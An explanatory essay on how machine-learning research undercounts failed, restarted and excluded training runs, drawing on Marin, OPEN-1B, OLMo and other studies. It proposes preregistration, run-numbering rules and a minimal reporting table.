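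Even an open project's counts can be hard to reconcile. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes "just over 1,000" small runs that Marin used to choose its data mix. A diagram in the article shows 872, and its caption doesn't explain the difference. The other runs may have failed, or they may not have suited the diagram. Marin has published its dataset of these runs, so readers can look into the difference.

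Marin's account of its 32-billion-parameter model describes several failures that the finished model's loss curve would not show. Before switching to QK-Norm, the team rebuilt the optimizer's state and then tried a different optimizer, and it discarded both attempts. Later it abandoned a complete final phase of training, 1.07 trillion tokens long, because the data was poorly shuffled and contained questions from GSM8K, a math benchmark. Marin's total of 6.4 trillion tokens leaves out the discarded attempts, which would bring it to about 7.5 trillion.

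Marin also published the abandoned version's scores. It scored 54.7 on GSM8K, against 69.1 after the team repeated the phase with cleaner data and better shuffling. The lower score was surprising because training on test questions usually raises a benchmark score, but the questions in the abandoned version's training data were in a different format from the standard test.

Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) explains that Marin put the predicted loss for its newest model, which has 535 billion parameters, on GitHub along with the architecture and data. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) adds that the team publicly predicted the final score on Paloma, a standard benchmark. Pretraining ended on November 5, and Dial's *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026) plots the loss at every logged step and marks where the data changed.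 A public forecast makes it hard to quietly drop a large run that goes badly, but it doesn't show which smaller runs the team left out when it made the forecast.

### Logs and audits of a single run

Ai2 publishes training logs and intermediate checkpoints for its OLMo models, which let outsiders check some published results. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) tested a public checkpoint of a 1-billion-parameter model and got exactly the score that Ai2 had reported on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. But logs of the final runs alone would not show any failures during development, and development took 82 percent of the computing time that Morrison and colleagues measured for Olmo 3.

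Outsiders can check every step of the training of OPEN-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters from the company Gensyn. This is normally impossible because chips round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can slightly change the total, and different chips use different orders. Gensyn wrote operations that give identical results on every supported chip, and fixed the order of the training data. An auditor can therefore repeat a step on an ordinary computer and compare the result with the published hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any number in a file changes.

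Engineering problems split the 400-billion-token run into seven segments. Each new segment started from an earlier checkpoint and repeated some steps, so the team could use hashes to confirm that it was continuing the same run.

The audit covers only the final run, so it can't show how many attempts came before it. Donaghy and colleagues also plot an earlier run, in which the gradients began to rise slowly after about 116 billion tokens because a faulty calculation was setting some of them to zero. The team fixed the fault, but its list of released materials doesn't mention that run's checkpoints.

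### An outcome for every launch

Naik and colleagues account for whole sets of runs in their study of small image classifiers. They planned 4,000 runs for each of six combinations of model and dataset and set the minimum accuracies before generating any data.

| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the minimum accuracy | 15,022 | 63.1% |
| Finished below it | 6,873 | 28.9% |
| Numerical crash | 1,893 | 8.0% |

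The total is 23,788 runs, 212 short of the plan. Twelve runs produced no output, perhaps because the cluster stopped the jobs before training began. The other 200 rows were duplicates, which the researchers removed. This left one combination with 3,790 distinct runs instead of 4,000, and missing output explains only ten of those 210 missing runs. It isn't clear whether the other 200 ever started, which a list of launches written in advance would show.

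*Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (Wong, 2026) describes a system that opens a record before each trial starts. An AI agent proposes a change to a training program. A separate control program checks whether the agent may make that change, evaluates the result and adds one entry to the log, whatever the outcome. It also creates a marker file before the trial and deletes it afterwards. If the whole system crashes, the leftover file blocks the next trial until someone has recorded the failure. Of 240 trials on a small language model, 151 crashed, and the log has an entry for each one.

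Wong also ran 50 trials with a version that logged only successes, so it recorded none of the 43 failures. In one set of 30, every trial failed, and the empty log looked as if nobody had run the experiment.

Even the protected system lost some records. In 15 sets of trials, a file had not reset properly between experiments. Wong reran those trials, but the rerun scripts deleted the original logs because they worked outside the control program. Wong discloses this, but nobody can check the deleted results. A copy on a server that the researchers can't edit would have prevented the loss.

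### Registering a sweep

Registration means filing a plan with a public registry before the results exist. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), a study of language models' reasoning, finalized its plan, recorded a hash of it and registered the plan with the Open Science Framework. Each part of the experiment then produced a file identifying the exact code, model and chip used.

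For a training sweep, the plan would list every run by size, settings and seed, and give each one a number before launch. It would define divergence, say when engineers may stop a run, and state the target quantity and the formula for the fit. Researchers would have to report an outcome for every numbered run, so a missing run would leave a visible gap in the list. They could still add runs, but would have to label them as unplanned.

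A mistake in a registration can make it look as if runs are missing. *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases* (2026) explains that its registration contains an outdated draft with 1,440 runs, uploaded by mistake, while the final plan had 960. OSF doesn't allow later uploads to a registration, so the draft couldn't be replaced. Without the explanation, a reader might think that 480 runs had disappeared. Plans also change for good reasons, so a useful record includes the changes. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) discloses two departures from its plan and gives a reason for every excluded run.

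A team could also run its sweep privately and register the plan afterwards. Dated records of computing use would help to expose this.

### Counting runs after a restart

Numbering the runs requires a rule for counting restarts. Marin lists six experiments for its 32-billion-parameter model: the original run, two failed rescues, the version with QK-Norm and two final phases. Three of them led to the finished model, so the project could be recorded as one successful attempt or as six experiments, half of which were discarded.

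One workable rule is to count a resumed run as the same run if it restarts from its own checkpoint with its settings, code and data plan unchanged. Any unplanned change starts a new branch, and the record shows which checkpoint the branch came from. Under this rule, OPEN-1B's seven segments would count as one run, and Marin's model would appear as a tree with several dead ends. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) registered a similar rule for testing prompts: a repair that changes the requests or the scoring needs a new namespace, or label.

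### A minimal report for 40 runs

The short version of Li and colleagues' checklist for scaling-law papers covers the number of models and their range of sizes, but has no separate entry for failed runs. Papers could report those runs in a small table, like this one for an invented sweep with ten seeds at each of four sizes.

| Parameters | Launched | Finished | Diverged | Stopped for other reasons | Finished but excluded | Used in the fit |
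|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 200 million | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 800 million | 10 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 3.2 billion | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 40 | 33 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 28 |

The report would also state the exclusion rule and when it was chosen. Here, the researchers excluded finished runs whose final loss was more than 0.1 nats above that of the best run of the same size. They chose this rule after the two smaller sizes finished but before launching the larger ones, so they couldn't have picked it for its effect on the largest models.

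Finally, the report would give the results with and without the exclusions. The predictions are for the reducible loss of a model with 12.8 billion parameters.

| Runs in the fit | Exponent | Predicted loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Best run at each size | 0.124 | 0.49 |
| Average of the 28 runs used | 0.123 | 0.51 |
| Average of all 33 finished runs | 0.103 | 0.56 |

Most of the difference comes from two runs of the largest model, which ended with reducible losses of 0.70 and 0.86, while the other four averaged 0.60. The best runs are the same under either treatment. None of the predictions includes the seven unfinished runs, so a laboratory planning a single launch would also need the first table, where the share of runs that finished falls from 100% to 60%.

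### Cost, secrecy and thin logs

The time and computing required are a stronger objection to auditing runs than to counting them. OPEN-1B's operations ran about five times slower than ordinary optimized code, and hashing every step reduced the speed by another 22 percent. The minimal report needs no extra training, and the software that launches jobs usually already lists them. Most of the work is recording why each run stopped while people still remember. Marin warns that its account of an earlier model, written after the run, may contain minor inaccuracies.

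Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because the number and size of a company's runs could reveal to competitors what it is working on and how much it is spending. The company could publish only percentages. It could also publish a hash of its list of runs now and the list itself years later. The hash would prove that nobody had changed the list in the meantime, but not that the list was complete. An outside reviewer would need confidential access to records of chip use to check that, much as METR had access to examples that Anthropic withheld from the public.

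Some logs also contain too little detail to explain a failure. Wong recorded all 151 crashes but couldn't determine why all 120 trials without a memory of earlier results had failed. Zhao and colleagues found that early logs predicted failure only weakly. A log with little detail is still enough to calculate a failure rate, such as the 63 percent of Wong's 240 trials that crashed. It isn't enough to justify excluding a run as an irrelevant accident, because that requires knowing why the run failed.

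### The decisive experiment

With complete records, researchers could test directly whether leaving out failures makes predictions worse. Marin's Delphi models are a partial precedent. *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, Marin's page for one of these models, reports that a law fitted to the smaller models predicted the loss of a 25-billion-parameter run to within 0.2 percent. Marin registered the forecast in advance and trained with several random seeds at each of the three largest computing budgets.

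The decisive version of the experiment would record the outcome of every run. With 75 seeds at each of the four sizes in the invented sweep, researchers would have about a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in the true failure rate from 5 percent at one size to 20 percent at another. They would fit one law to the runs that passed a registered filter, another to all finished runs, and a separate curve to the failure rate. They would publish all three predictions before launching 30 runs with 12.8 billion parameters.

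A single large run couldn't decide between the two laws. In the invented sweep they predict 0.51 and 0.56, but the higher figure comes from occasional bad runs, so an ordinary good run would end near 0.51 even if both laws were right. With 30 launches, the researchers could measure the average of the runs that pass the filter, the average of all finished runs, and the share of runs that fail, and compare each with its prediction. If the filtered law was wrong even about the runs that pass the filter, leaving runs out would have distorted the curve. If it was accurate, the remaining question would be whether readers also need the other two numbers.

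At 20 tokens per parameter, the 300 smaller runs would take about 10^23 FLOPs, as much as the largest Delphi run. The 30 larger ones would take about six times that. All 330 runs would use a little over a quarter of the training compute for Marin's 535-billion-parameter model.

The choice of training recipe could determine the result. None of the 220 runs on clean data by Zhang and colleagues diverged, and a recipe that stable would leave no failed runs to exclude. A very unstable recipe might show a bias that laboratories rarely encounter. Repeating the experiment with a higher learning rate would double the cost but would show how quickly the bias grows as failures become more common.
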